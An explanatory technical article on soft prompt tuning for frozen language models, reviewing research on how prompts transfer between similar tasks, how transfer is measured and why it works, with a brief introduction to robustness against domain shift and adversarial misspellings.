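# Soft prompts: transfer between similar tasks and weakness against adversarial inputs

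## What is a soft prompt, and what do transfer and robustness mean for it?

A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors placed before a language model's input to steer the model towards one task without changing its weights. Different soft prompts can make the same model sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, or judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The standard form of prompt tuning, the method for finding these vectors, comes from *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021). *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes soft prompts as a prevalent and lightweight way of tuning large language models.

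### Tokens, embeddings and frozen weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a vector of $e$ numbers that represents it inside the model. A text of $n$ tokens therefore enters the model as a table with $n$ rows and $e$ columns. In T5-XXL, the largest of the Google models that Lester and colleagues used, $e$ is 4,096.

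The table then passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers transform each position separately. The model ends by computing a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and it uses these probabilities to produce its output one token at a time. Because attention links the positions, adding material in front of a text changes what the layers compute for that text. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) gives a simple example in which putting "Barack" in front raises the probability of "Obama" as the next word, without any change to the model.

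A model's weights are the numbers that define its embeddings and layers. Pretraining on a large body of text sets these numbers. A model is frozen if later training changes none of them.

To use a text generator as a classifier, Lester and colleagues treat the label as a piece of text. The correct output for an unfavourable review might be the word "negative", and classification depends on how probable the model makes that word. RoBERTa, a smaller model from 2019 used in much of the research on soft prompts, was pretrained to fill in blanked-out words. In *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) put a blank in front of RoBERTa's prompt and train the prompt so that the model fills the blank with the label.

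### How prompt tuning works

Training starts from a set of labelled examples, each with an input text $X$ and a correct label $Y$. The experimenter picks a prompt length $p$ and fills a table $P_e$ of $p$ rows and $e$ columns with starting values.

1. The frozen model looks up the embeddings of the $n$ input tokens, which gives the table $X_e$ of size $n \times e$.
2. The prompt goes on top of that table. The result, $[P_e; X_e]$, has $p + n$ rows, and the layers process it as they would any other input.
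3. The model assigns a probability to the correct label.
4. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute how a small change in each number would alter the result, runs back through all the layers as far as the prompt. The update then changes the $p \times e$ values of the prompt and nothing else.

Written out, with $\theta$ for the frozen weights, training looks for the prompt that solves

$$\max_{P_e} \sum_{(X,Y)} \log \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}\big(Y \mid [P_e; X_e]\big).$$

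The maximisation uses the weights $\theta$ in every computation but does not change them. Lester and colleagues trained the prompt for 30,000 steps, with 32 examples in each.

A soft prompt has very few trained values compared with the model. Five prompt tokens in T5-XXL make $5 \times 4{,}096 = 20{,}480$ values, or about one for every 540,000 of the model's 11 billion frozen weights. The original experiments usually used 100 tokens, which make 409,600 values, still about 27,000 times fewer than the model's weights. A server can hold one copy of the model and swap prompts in and out, or process inputs for several tasks in the same batch.

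The best length and starting values for a soft prompt depend on the size of the model. Lester and colleagues tried lengths from 1 to 150 vectors, starting from random numbers, embeddings of common words, or embeddings of the label words. For most model sizes, one vector was too few, and going beyond 20 brought only small gains. T5-XXL, which has 11 billion weights, did well even with one vector, and the choice of starting values no longer mattered at that size. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight English language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning scored lower than full training of the weights in the smaller T5 models but matched it in T5-XXL.

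Because the model's weights are frozen, the prompt has to work with whatever the model learned in pretraining. T5 was pretrained to fill in stretches of text that had been cut out, with special marker tokens to show where each one belonged, so every output it had trained on began with a marker. Retraining the weights easily removes the tendency to start with a marker. Lester and colleagues suspected that a prompt alone could not, so they trained T5 for a further 100,000 steps on ordinary text continuation before freezing it. Without that extra training, several mid-sized models never produced a valid label on many of the tasks, and scored zero on them.

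The training objective doesn't require the learned vectors to resemble words. When Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary embeddings closest to each vector of a trained prompt, they found sensible clusters, such as "technology", "technologies" and "technological". But the prompts as sequences showed little that a person could interpret, so people have to run a soft prompt to find out what it does.

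### How it differs from other ways of adapting a model

A written prompt, or hard prompt, consists of tokens from the vocabulary, so its writer can only choose among existing embeddings. Like soft prompt tuning, Li and Liang's prefix-tuning trains vectors and freezes the model, but it supplies the vectors at every layer, not just at the input. LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds to it the product $BA$ of two much smaller trainable matrices. An engineer can later merge $BA$ into $W_0$. Full fine-tuning updates all the pretrained weights, so each task ends up with its own copy of the whole model.

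The gap between written and soft prompts is partly due to how each can be searched for. Training can adjust a soft prompt slightly in whatever direction lowers the error, but a written prompt can only change by swapping whole tokens. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best written prompt for a given transformer and task is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves all such problems in reasonable time), even when prompt length is limited. They also prove that written prompts of limited length cannot make a fixed transformer solve every task, and contrast this with earlier proofs that soft prompts can make a transformer memorise any finite dataset. These results concern what some prompt could do in principle, and don't show that gradient descent will find such a prompt in a model like T5 or that the prompt would work well on new inputs.

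Fine-tuning, LoRA and adapters (small trainable layers between the frozen ones) all change the function that the model applies to its input. Prompt tuning leaves that function fixed and adds new material to the input, a distinction Lester and colleagues draw when comparing it with adapters. This matters for robustness because if the frozen model processes an odd spelling badly, a soft prompt cannot repair the layers responsible and can only change the context in which they operate.

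Prompt tuning also has practical drawbacks. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) reports that training converges slowly, is sensitive to the starting values and the learning rate, and needs a fair amount of data. Su and colleagues found that prompt tuning took much more training time than fine-tuning on the same task, even though it trains far fewer values. Hu and colleagues add that each position given to a prompt leaves one fewer for the input, which they suspect hurts performance.

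### Transfer

One reason to reuse a prompt is that training is slow. Researchers call the task a prompt was trained on the source task, and the task it is reused for the target task. They also group tasks by type. In sentiment analysis, the model judges whether a text is favourable or unfavourable; in paraphrase detection, whether two texts mean the same; and in natural language inference, whether one sentence follows from another. Two datasets of the same type can still look quite different, for example when one contains full-length film reviews and the other contains single sentences from reviews.

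In zero-shot transfer, the experimenter puts the trained prompt from the source task in front of inputs from the target task and measures the result without further training. In transfer by initialisation, the source prompt supplies the starting values for $P_e$, which are then trained on the target task. Vu, Lester and colleagues (2021) developed this second procedure in *SPoT*, mainly to raise accuracy on models too small for plain prompt tuning to work well. Su and colleagues studied both procedures but focused more on saving training time.

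A claim about "transferable prompts" may refer to zero-shot performance or to initialisation. A good zero-shot score means that the source prompt already works on the target task without further training. A gain from initialisation means only that the source prompt was a better starting point for training than random numbers or word embeddings, which could be true even if its zero-shot score was poor.

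Papers usually report zero-shot results as relative transfer, which is the source prompt's score on the target task divided by the score of the target task's own prompt. If the target's own prompt gets 90% of the answers right and the source prompt gets 81%, relative transfer is 90%. This ratio makes weak prompts look better than they are. On a task with two equally common labels, random guessing gets 50%, which in this example would count as a relative transfer of 56%. Su and colleagues included random, untrained prompts in their comparison, and the gap between the source prompt's score and the scores of those prompts shows whether anything transferred.

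All of this assumes a single frozen model. A prompt cannot simply move to a different model, because the two have different embedding spaces.

### Robustness

Robustness is how well a model performs when the inputs in use differ from the inputs in training. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) considers a model trained on examples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and tested on examples $(x', y')$ from another distribution $\mathcal{D}'$. It measures robustness by how often the model's prediction $f(x')$ equals the correct label $y'$. The kind of robustness being measured depends on where $\mathcal{D}'$ comes from.

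It may come from ordinary variety in language. Suppose that a sentiment prompt was trained on film reviews, with sentences like this (invented) one:

> A slow, joyless film with a wooden lead.

and that its owner then uses it on social media posts about electronics:

> ugh, third charger this year to die on me

Both are negative, but the vocabulary, punctuation and subject have changed. This is domain shift, a change in the kind of text that nobody designed to cause errors. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists similar cases, such as the change from film reviews to tweets and from fiction to Wikipedia. When the source and target tasks are of the same type and differ only in the kind of text, a test of zero-shot transfer also tests robustness to domain shift. *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt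 Tuning* (Ackermann and Ohmer, 2023) therefore counts transferability as one form of robustness.

The change may also be deliberate. Take the film review again, with one letter replaced by a zero:

> A slow, j0yless film with a wooden lead.

An adversarial input is one that someone has changed, usually slightly and without changing its meaning, so that the model gets it wrong. For example, a model might correctly call a film review negative, then call it positive after someone adds a misspelling that a person would hardly notice. *Adversarial GLUE*, a set of adversarial inputs that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) compiled, contains misspellings as well as synonyms, paraphrases and irrelevant additions such as a random web address. Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs altered in these ways, and clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered inputs.

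The charger post is much further from the training text than the misspelt review is, but only the review was chosen because a model gets it wrong. An attacker tries many small changes and keeps those that produce an error. Testing under domain shift therefore measures something like average performance on unfamiliar text, while an attacker searches for the worst case close to familiar text.

Altered examples need to be checked to make sure they keep the original meaning, because automatic attacks often change it. *Adversarial GLUE* had to filter out around 90% of its automatically altered examples because they either changed the meaning or misled human annotators too. A low score on unfiltered attacks could reflect bad examples as much as a weak model.

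Robustness results also depend on which model the attacker searched against. Many test sets contain inputs that attackers developed against a surrogate model and then tried on other models. An adaptive attack searches against the system under test, including its soft prompt and any defence, and is normally harder to withstand.

In all these cases the attacker controls the input text, and the prompt keeps its trained values. In an attack on the prompt, the attacker changes the $p \times e$ values themselves, either in the stored file or by tampering with the training data, and the damage can affect every input that later passes through the model. Wang, Wang and Yang treat attacks on training data and on weights as a related but separate line of research for the same reason. Some attacks on the input add one fixed phrase that causes errors in almost any text. These are still attacks on the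 input, because the phrase arrives with the text and leaves the owner's prompt unchanged, though in form the phrase is much like a prompt. The full name of WARP, a close relative of prompt tuning, reflects this resemblance, since it stands for "Word-level Adversarial ReProgramming".

Ackermann and Ohmer found that soft prompts tuned for one task also work on other tasks of the same type, even when the kind of text changes. But the same prompts do badly on adversarial data, some of which differs from ordinary text by only a few characters.

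## How well does a prompt trained on one task work on another?

The first transfer tests compared soft prompts with fine-tuning. Lester and colleagues reasoned that fine-tuning can overwrite a model's general grasp of language with quirks of the training set, such as words that happen to appear with certain answers. They expected soft prompts to be less prone to this because the model stays frozen, and therefore to work better than fine-tuning when the kind of text changes.

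### Prompts against fine-tuning on new domains

To test this, Lester and colleagues trained a prompt on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a stretch of the passage. They ran it without further training on six other question-answering sets in the same format, and did the same with a copy of the model fine-tuned on SQuAD. On SQuAD itself, the prompt scored 94.8 and the fine-tuned model 94.9. These are F1 scores, which here measure, from 0 to 100, how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one.

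| Test set | Kind of text | Fine-tuned model | Soft prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| RACE | Exams | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

The prompt scores 2.0 points higher than fine-tuning on average, but nearly all of that comes from TextbookQA. Without it, the prompt is 0.1 points behind. The TextbookQA gap is several times larger than the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 3.7 and 2.9 points), so it is probably real, but it comes from only one dataset. Lester and colleagues also interpret the results as showing larger gains for larger changes of domain. TextbookQA and DROP fit that interpretation, but fine-tuning did better on DuoRC, even though its text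 is about films.

A second test measured transfer between two paraphrase detection datasets. QQP contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, and MRPC contains pairs of sentences from news articles. A prompt trained on QQP classified 76.3% of MRPC pairs correctly, compared with 73.1% for a model fine-tuned on QQP. With training on MRPC and testing on QQP, the prompt scored 75.4% and the fine-tuned model 74.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

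Both tests compare a transferred prompt with a transferred fine-tuned model. Neither includes a prompt trained on the target set, so they don't measure how much performance a prompt loses in transfer.

### Transfer within and between types of task

Su and colleagues made that comparison using 17 datasets of six types: sentiment analysis (six datasets), natural language inference (three), and ethical judgement, paraphrase detection, question answering and summarisation (two each). They trained a prompt of 100 vectors on each dataset and then tried it on every other dataset. The main models were T5-XXL and RoBERTa-large, which has about 330 million weights. RoBERTa can fill in only a fixed number of tokens, so they tested it only on the 13 classification datasets and not on question answering or summarisation.

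Prompts generally worked well on other tasks of the same type. Some beat the target task's own prompt, especially when the source dataset was larger. On RoBERTa-large, a prompt trained on IMDB, a large set of film reviews, did better on the smaller Movie Rationales set than the prompt trained on that set. On T5-XXL, a prompt trained on restaurant reviews did better on laptop reviews than the laptop prompt. On tasks of a different type, a borrowed prompt often did no better than a random, untrained one, although on T5-XXL prompts for question answering and summarisation transferred to sentiment analysis to some extent. Transfer between types was also poor on the smaller versions of both models.

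Su and colleagues tested whether the failures came from the tasks' different label words. A sentiment prompt trains the model towards "positive" and "negative", while the inference tasks need "yes", "no" and sometimes "neutral". Using RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of the model, they replaced the labels of all the tasks with the same set of numbers and trained the prompts again. Transfer between types generally did not improve, and they concluded that the types require different abilities.

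The check doesn't rule out that shared labels help transfer *within* a type. In the main experiment, all the sentiment datasets used "positive" and "negative" (three also used "moderate"), and both paraphrase datasets used "true" and "false". When a prompt was reused on another dataset of the same type, the only labels it might not have been trained on were therefore "moderate" and "neutral".

Label words seem to matter in an experiment from *Task Prompt Vectors* (Belanec, Ostermann and colleagues, 2024), which used T5-base, a model with about 220 million weights. One source task was DBPedia, where the model names the topic of an encyclopedia entry, and one target was AG News, where it names the topic of a news story. The two tasks are of the same type but have different lists of topics. With the DBPedia prompt and no further training, the model scored an F1 of 0 on AG News, probably because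 it never wrote any of the AG News labels. (In classification, F1 combines the share of a label's cases that the model finds with the share of its uses of that label that are right.) But the DBPedia prompt was a useful starting point for AG News, which the score of 0 didn't show. After training on just 100 AG News examples, it reached 83.4, while a prompt from a random start reached 50.4.

### How much of a good score is chance?

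Zero-shot scores can also overstate transfer. Su and colleagues report relative transfer, which is a prompt's score divided by the score of the prompt trained on the target task, and this ratio includes correct guesses. On T5-XXL, the MRPC prompt gets 86.3% of MRPC right and a random prompt gets 67.0%. The random prompt therefore has a relative transfer of 78%, although nothing has transferred.

A random prompt's accuracy varies widely between tasks. The table shows accuracies on T5-XXL from Su and colleagues, and the ratio calculated from them.

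| Target | Type | Own prompt | Random prompt | Random prompt as relative transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Sentiment, 3 labels | 88.1 | 17.0 | 19% |
| Laptop reviews | Sentiment, 3 labels | 76.6 | 19.8 | 26% |
| MNLI | Inference, 3 labels | 90.5 | 31.8 | 35% |
| QQP | Paraphrase, 2 labels | 90.0 | 36.4 | 40% |
| IMDB | Sentiment, 2 labels | 96.5 | 49.7 | 52% |
| Justice | Ethics, 2 labels | 92.5 | 50.0 | 54% |
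| MRPC | Paraphrase, 2 labels | 86.3 | 67.0 | 78% |

A relative transfer of 75% would thus be a strong result on restaurant reviews and worse than nothing on MRPC. One simple correction is to measure how much of the distance between the random prompt and the target's own prompt the source prompt covers. With $s$ for the source prompt's score, $o$ for the own prompt's and $r$ for the random prompt's, this is

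$$\frac{s - r}{o - r}.$$

A source prompt with 90% relative transfer covers 88% of that distance on restaurant reviews but only 55% on MRPC.

The random prompt isn't always the right zero point, though. On restaurant reviews it scores well below the one in three expected from blind guessing, probably because the model gives almost every review the same label when the prompt is untrained, and that label is rare. QQP has two labels, so a model that gets 36.4% right would get 63.6% right if its answers were swapped. The fair value of $r$ on QQP is therefore at least 63.6.

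The T5-XXL scores from Su and colleagues can be used to roughly interpret the paraphrase results from Lester and colleagues. If those scores indicate how a random prompt and a prompt trained on the target task would have performed, the QQP prompt closed about 48% of the gap between the two on MRPC, and the MRPC prompt closed about 45% of it on QQP. These figures are approximate because the models and training in the two papers may not match exactly, but they suggest that a prompt transferred between the two paraphrase datasets kept about half the gain over a random prompt that training on the target dataset would have given.

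The problem is worse on small models, because the target task's own prompt scores lower there and chance accuracy makes up more of the ratio. Ackermann and Ohmer found transfer between tasks of the same type using RoBERTa-base and T5-base, with eight ordinary datasets and five prompts for each. Their MRPC prompts averaged only 74.8% on RoBERTa-base, and Su and colleagues measured 68.0% for a random prompt on the same model. Dividing 68.0 by 74.8 gives an untrained prompt a relative transfer of 91%. On T5-base, the prompts for the justice dataset averaged 59.1%, so a prompt that got half the answers right would have a relative transfer of 85%.

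The sentiment results are less affected by this weakness. The IMDB prompts averaged 90.4% on RoBERTa-base, where a random prompt gets about 51%. A random prompt would therefore have a relative transfer of only 56%, so high figures there can't come from guessing. Of the task types in this experiment, sentiment analysis gives the strongest evidence that prompts transfer, and the ethics datasets give the weakest.

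### Source prompts as starting points

To test transfer by initialisation, Su and colleagues took the source prompt with the best zero-shot score on each target task and trained it further on that task. On T5-XXL, 13 of the 17 tasks ended with a higher score than from a random start, and four ended lower. Most of the changes were below 2 points. The two large ones were gains, from 76.6 to 84.2 on laptop reviews and from 87.0 to 95.3 on deontology, an ethics dataset. Restaurant reviews fell from 90.1 to 88.6, and justice from 92.5 to 90.7. On RoBERTa-large, seven tasks improved, three tied and three got worse. Both paraphrase datasets got worse, QQP falling from 88.9 to 86.1 and MRPC from 81.2 to 79.2.

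The smaller changes may not be meaningful, because Su and colleagues report no measure of variation between runs for these scores. They also report two scores for the ordinary restaurant prompt on T5-XXL, 90.1 in one comparison and 88.1 in another. If 88.1 is used as the baseline, the loss of 1.5 points becomes a gain of 0.5.

The savings in training time depend heavily on the model. Su and colleagues counted a prompt as converged once 300 steps had passed without the training loss falling or the evaluation score rising. On T5-XXL, prompts for SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews) and SNLI (an inference dataset) converged about 50 times faster from a source prompt than from a random start, but prompts for QQP converged no faster. On RoBERTa-large, the largest speed-up was 1.9 times, and five of the 13 tasks took longer than from a random start. These figures exclude the time spent making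 the source prompts and trying them out.

Vu and colleagues report a larger gain in accuracy. They trained one prompt on GLUE, a mixture of eight language-understanding tasks, and used it as the starting point for each task in SuperGLUE. The average SuperGLUE score on T5-Base rose from 63.1 to 73.2, a gain of 10.1 points. But the prompts that scored 73.2 were also trained for longer, for 262,144 steps instead of 30,000. Vu and colleagues also tested the other two combinations of starting point and training length, so the two effects can be separated.

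| Training steps | No transfer | Start from the GLUE prompt | Gain from transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 63.1 | 70.7 | 7.6 |
| 262,144 | 66.6 | 73.2 | 6.6 |

When the baseline is trained for just as long, transfer adds 6.6 points, and the other 3.5 points of the gain come from longer training. On GLUE, the same comparison reduces the reported gain from 4.4 points to 1.6. If the baselines at other model sizes also used the short schedule, as the T5-Base baseline did, then the gains at those sizes also include the effect of longer training. This would apply to T5-XXL, where SPoT raised the score from 88.8 to 91.2.

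A transfer gain of 6.6 points is still substantial, and a single source task was enough to achieve much of it. Without transfer, prompts averaged 66.6 on SuperGLUE. A prompt trained only on MNLI, a large inference dataset, raised the average to 72.6, and one trained only on SQuAD raised it to 72.0. A mixture of ordinary web text and 55 labelled datasets raised it only to 67.9, and Vu and colleagues suspect that the tasks in this mixture interfered with one another. A mixture of translation tasks lowered the average to 65.3, and a mixture of commonsense reasoning tasks lowered it to 64.0.

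### When a source prompt does harm

Starting from a source prompt can make performance on the target task worse than starting from scratch, which researchers call negative transfer. To see how often this happens, Vu and colleagues paired each of 16 source tasks with each of 10 target tasks, for 160 pairs in total, and tested them on T5-Base. The target tasks all had fewer than 10,000 training examples, because transfer should help most when data is scarce. They trained each source prompt for 262,144 steps and each target prompt for 100,000, and repeated every experiment three times.

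In 60 of the 160 pairs, transfer lowered the average score. Many of these differences are within the variation between runs, but some are far outside it. The clearest case is CB, an inference dataset with only 250 training examples. Plain prompt tuning scored 92.7 on CB, and 14 of the 16 source prompts lowered that score. The prompt from ReCoRD, a question-answering dataset, lowered it the most, to 74.1. ReCoRD was also the best source for WSC, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, where it raised the score from 71.5 to 77.2.

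Task type only partly predicts which of these will happen. MNLI, DocNLI, CB and RTE are all inference datasets. The MNLI prompt raised CB to 97.0, the best result from any source, but the DocNLI prompt lowered CB to 87.2 and slightly lowered RTE, even though DocNLI is more than twice the size of MNLI. The MNLI prompt also improved the average on all ten targets, including question answering and word meaning. Vu and colleagues suggest that large datasets which require reasoning about how sentences relate make good sources. DocNLI seems to fit that description, so the explanation must be incomplete.

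These results do not contradict the within-type transfer that Su and colleagues found. Su and colleagues tested prompts zero-shot, while Vu and colleagues trained each source prompt for another 100,000 steps on the target task. A poor result after that much training suggests that the source prompt started gradient descent in a bad region that it did not escape. This seems to have happened with transfer from HellaSwag, a commonsense dataset, to CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical. The three runs averaged 32.7, compared with 52.9 without transfer, and had a standard deviation of 23.6, so at least one probably failed completely.

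### Choosing a source prompt

When Vu and colleagues used hindsight to pick the best of 48 source prompts (three from each of 16 tasks) for each target task, the average score over the ten targets rose from 74.7 to 80.7. Finding the best prompt this way takes 48 training runs for each new task, so they looked for a method that needed less training.

Their solution uses the prompts themselves to judge how similar two tasks are. They train a prompt on the new task for 10,000 steps and compare it with prompts from the source tasks at the same stage of training. For two prompts of length $L$, with vectors $e^1_i$ and $e^2_j$, the similarity is the average cosine over all pairs of vectors:

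$$\mathrm{sim}(t^1, t^2) = \frac{1}{L^2} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} \cos\big(e^1_i, e^2_j\big).$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The method ranks the source prompts by this similarity, trains on the target task starting from each of the top $k$, and keeps the best result.

With $k = 1$, the average rose from 74.7 to 76.7, a third of the gain available with hindsight. It reached 77.5 with $k = 3$ and 80.0 with $k = 15$, which requires 15 full training runs for one target. Vu and colleagues say that $k = 15$ cuts the search by 69% while keeping 90% of the gain, though the 90% comes from a close variant of the similarity measure, which reached 80.1.

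Part of the rise with $k$ may be unrelated to similarity. Keeping the best of 15 runs gives a higher score than a single run even if all 15 have the same true quality, because scores vary by chance. The baseline of 74.7 is an average over runs, so it isn't raised in this way. The effect should be strongest on targets as small as CB, where scores moved by several points between runs. The figure for $k = 1$ doesn't have this problem, so it is the fairest measure of how well the ranking works.

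Vu and colleagues also found that similarity predicted the benefit better for some targets than for others, with a statistically significant correlation on four of the ten. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one MNLI prompt removed 19% of the errors even though its cosine similarity to the target was only 0.4. Su and colleagues found that the overlap in the neurons two prompts activate predicts zero-shot transfer better than the similarity of their vectors does.

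### Adding prompts together

A source prompt for several tasks at once normally requires training on all of them together, and training again whenever the list of tasks changes. Belanec and colleagues tried to avoid this by treating what a prompt has learned as a vector that they can add to others. If $\theta_{\text{start}}$ holds the prompt's values before training and $\theta_t$ its values after training on task $t$, the task prompt vector is the difference

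$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_{\text{start}}.$$

Adding $\tau_a + \tau_b$ to a set of starting values combines tasks $a$ and $b$. This needs no further training once the separate prompts are trained.

The method is useful only if a vector from one random start works when added to another. Belanec and colleagues tested this on T5-base with ten starts and six tasks. Five of the tasks lost less than a point. For example, the score on QNLI, an inference dataset, went from 93.3 to 93.2. The score on TREC, in which the model sorts questions by topic, fell from 95.5 to 26.5. The researchers suspect that TREC is harder for T5-base to learn, and its scores varied more between runs even with the original start.

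They then used sums of two vectors as source prompts for new tasks of the same type. The table compares the F1 scores of these sums with those of the best single source prompt and a prompt trained on both source tasks together. SciTail is an inference dataset built from science questions.

| Target and amount of training | Random start | Best single source | Trained on both sources | Sum of two vectors |
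|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail, zero-shot | 54.9 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| SciTail, 100 examples | 75.6 | 87.8 | 87.7 | 88.1 |
| AG News, 100 examples | 50.4 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| IMDB, zero-shot | 77.2 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 90.1 |
| IMDB, 100 examples | 89.4 | 90.3 | 90.8 | 90.4 |

The sum does about as well as the alternatives, with an accuracy advantage of at most 1.1 points. Its benefit is convenience, because a new task needs only one new prompt and an addition. The choice of sources also matters. On SciTail, the MNLI prompt alone scored 70.4 zero-shot, but the QNLI prompt alone scored 57.7, barely more than a random start. MNLI and QNLI are both inference datasets, so this is another case in which two sources of the right type differ widely.

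In these results, most of the benefit of transfer comes when the target task has few examples. On IMDB, a randomly initialized prompt scored 77.2 with no training, far above guessing, and training on 100 examples brought it within 1.4 points of the best alternative. Vu and colleagues note that the original T5 models trained on some labelled tasks during pretraining, which may explain why the untrained prompt did so well. If so, part of the apparent transfer on these models came from pretraining rather than the source prompt.

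Belanec and colleagues also tested each summed prompt on the two source tasks it came from. Across 15 pairs, most of the two-label tasks kept their original performance. In other pairs, only one of the two tasks did, and good pairs had to be found by testing.

### Text generation and decoder-only models

Nearly all of these experiments used T5 or RoBERTa, and most used classification tasks. Current chatbots mostly run on decoder-only models, which read a text from left to right and continue it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *How Does In-Context Learning Help Prompt Tuning?*, studied three such models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and tested transfer across five tasks that require the model to write more than a label. In ToTTo and DART, the model describes a table or a set of facts in a sentence. In Spider and MTOP, it turns a request into a database query or another formal expression.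 In Logic2Text, it puts a logical expression into words.

Prompts trained on one of these tasks generally failed on the others when used alone. Su and colleagues also found poor transfer between types of task. The outputs differed much more here, and a prompt that makes the model write database queries is unlikely to produce good English sentences.

Sun and colleagues then added in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from examples in its input, without training. They placed one worked example between the soft prompt and each input, chosen automatically from the target task's training set for its similarity to that input. With the example in place, the borrowed prompts often helped. On ToTTo, the example alone gave a BLEU score of 35.1, and putting a prompt trained on DART in front of it raised the score to 41.7. BLEU measures how closely the model's wording matches a reference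 text.

The worked example probably shows the model what kind of output to produce, which the borrowed prompt gets wrong on its own, while the prompt contributes something more general. Sun and colleagues conclude that prompts hold information that applies to other tasks and help the model make better use of examples. In their experiments, though, three worked examples without a soft prompt scored 41.3 on ToTTo, so the DART prompt was worth about as much as two more examples. A single random example without a prompt scored 5.8, so most of the performance comes from finding an example that closely matches the input.

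That is unusually easy on ToTTo, because more than 85% of its test inputs have a very similar example in the training set, often from the same web page. The model can do well by copying that example's sentence and changing the names and numbers. A task without such close matches would be a harder test of the repair.

Sun and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to models with more than about a billion weights. Belanec and colleagues used a larger decoder-only model, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, and found that they could move task prompt vectors between random starts without loss, even for TREC (95.8 before and 96.0 after). They did not test transfer between tasks on this model, so neither experiment shows how well a prompt trained for one task would work on another in a decoder-only model of that size.

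## Why do prompts transfer between tasks of the same kind?

The leading explanation is that a soft prompt adds little new ability and mostly activates abilities that the frozen model gained in pretraining. Prompts trained on film reviews and on restaurant reviews would both activate the ability to tell praise from complaint, so each would work on the other kind of review. A prompt trained on a paraphrase task would activate a different ability and fail on both kinds of review.

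If this is right, prompts that work on each other's tasks should have similar effects inside the model. The parts they affect should carry information about the task before anyone trains a prompt. And prompt tuning should work poorly on tasks that need something the model did not learn in pretraining.

### Do prompts that transfer activate the same neurons?

At each position in the text, a feed-forward layer multiplies the vector $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function $f$:

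$$a = f(xK^\top + b_1).$$

Each entry of $a$ is the activation of one neuron. A second matrix then turns the activations into the layer's output.

Su and colleagues used these activations to compare prompts. They gave the model a trained prompt with no input sentence after it, and recorded which neurons had a positive activation at the position where the model produces its answer. Writing 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one gives a list $AS(P)$ for each prompt $P$. Neuron overlap is the cosine between two such lists:

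$$ON(P_1, P_2) = \frac{AS(P_1) \cdot AS(P_2)}{\lVert AS(P_1)\rVert \, \lVert AS(P_2)\rVert}.$$

If each prompt activates 1,000 neurons and 400 of them are the same, the overlap is 0.4.

The other measures Su and colleagues tried compare the prompt vectors directly. One is the averaged cosine that Vu and colleagues used to choose source prompts. Another compares the two prompts position by position, and two more use distance instead of the cosine. For each target task, Su and colleagues ranked the source prompts by similarity and by zero-shot score. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% when they agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

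| Measure of similarity | RoBERTa-large | T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron overlap, top three layers | 49.7 | 36.9 |
| Neuron overlap, all layers | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| Cosine, averaged over all pairs | 44.7 | 33.5 |
| Cosine, position by position | 24.8 | 31.6 |
| Distance, position by position | 22.6 | 12.9 |
| Distance, averaged over all pairs | 2.8 | −2.5 |

From these results, Su and colleagues conclude that a prompt's effect on the model matters more for transfer than the position of its vectors. But even the best correlations are modest. Squaring them suggests that they account for roughly 25% of the variation in rank on RoBERTa-large and 14% on T5-XXL. A measure that only identified which tasks were of the same type would also score fairly well, because prompts transfer much better within types.

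With the top three layers, neuron overlap beats the averaged cosine by only 5.0 points on RoBERTa-large and 3.4 on T5-XXL. With all layers, its lead shrinks to 0.9 points on RoBERTa-large, and it trails by 1.5 on T5-XXL.

Which measure predicts transfer better also depends on the mix of tasks. On RoBERTa-large, neuron overlap does much better than the averaged cosine when the target is a sentiment task (70.9 against 38.2), but much worse when it is an inference task (45.6 against 77.1) or a paraphrase task (28.9 against 47.8). On T5-XXL, overlap does worst on summarisation (11.1 against 49.9). The overall figures are averages over target tasks, six of which are sentiment tasks. When each type of task is weighted equally, the averaged cosine does better on both RoBERTa-large (43.9 against 39.7) and T5-XXL (35.9 against 35.3). These correlations therefore don't establish that neuron overlap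 is the better predictor.

Overlap in activated neurons also predicts transfer less well as T5 grows. Its correlation with transfer falls from 52.5% on T5-small to 49.1% on T5-base and 36.9% on T5-XXL. Su and colleagues suspect that larger models have several sets of neurons that serve the same function, so two prompts can have the same effect while activating different neurons. When they trained three prompts per task and counted only the neurons that all three activated, the correlation on T5-XXL rose to 46.3%. This fits their explanation, but combining three prompts also removes noise, which might improve the other measures' correlations too.

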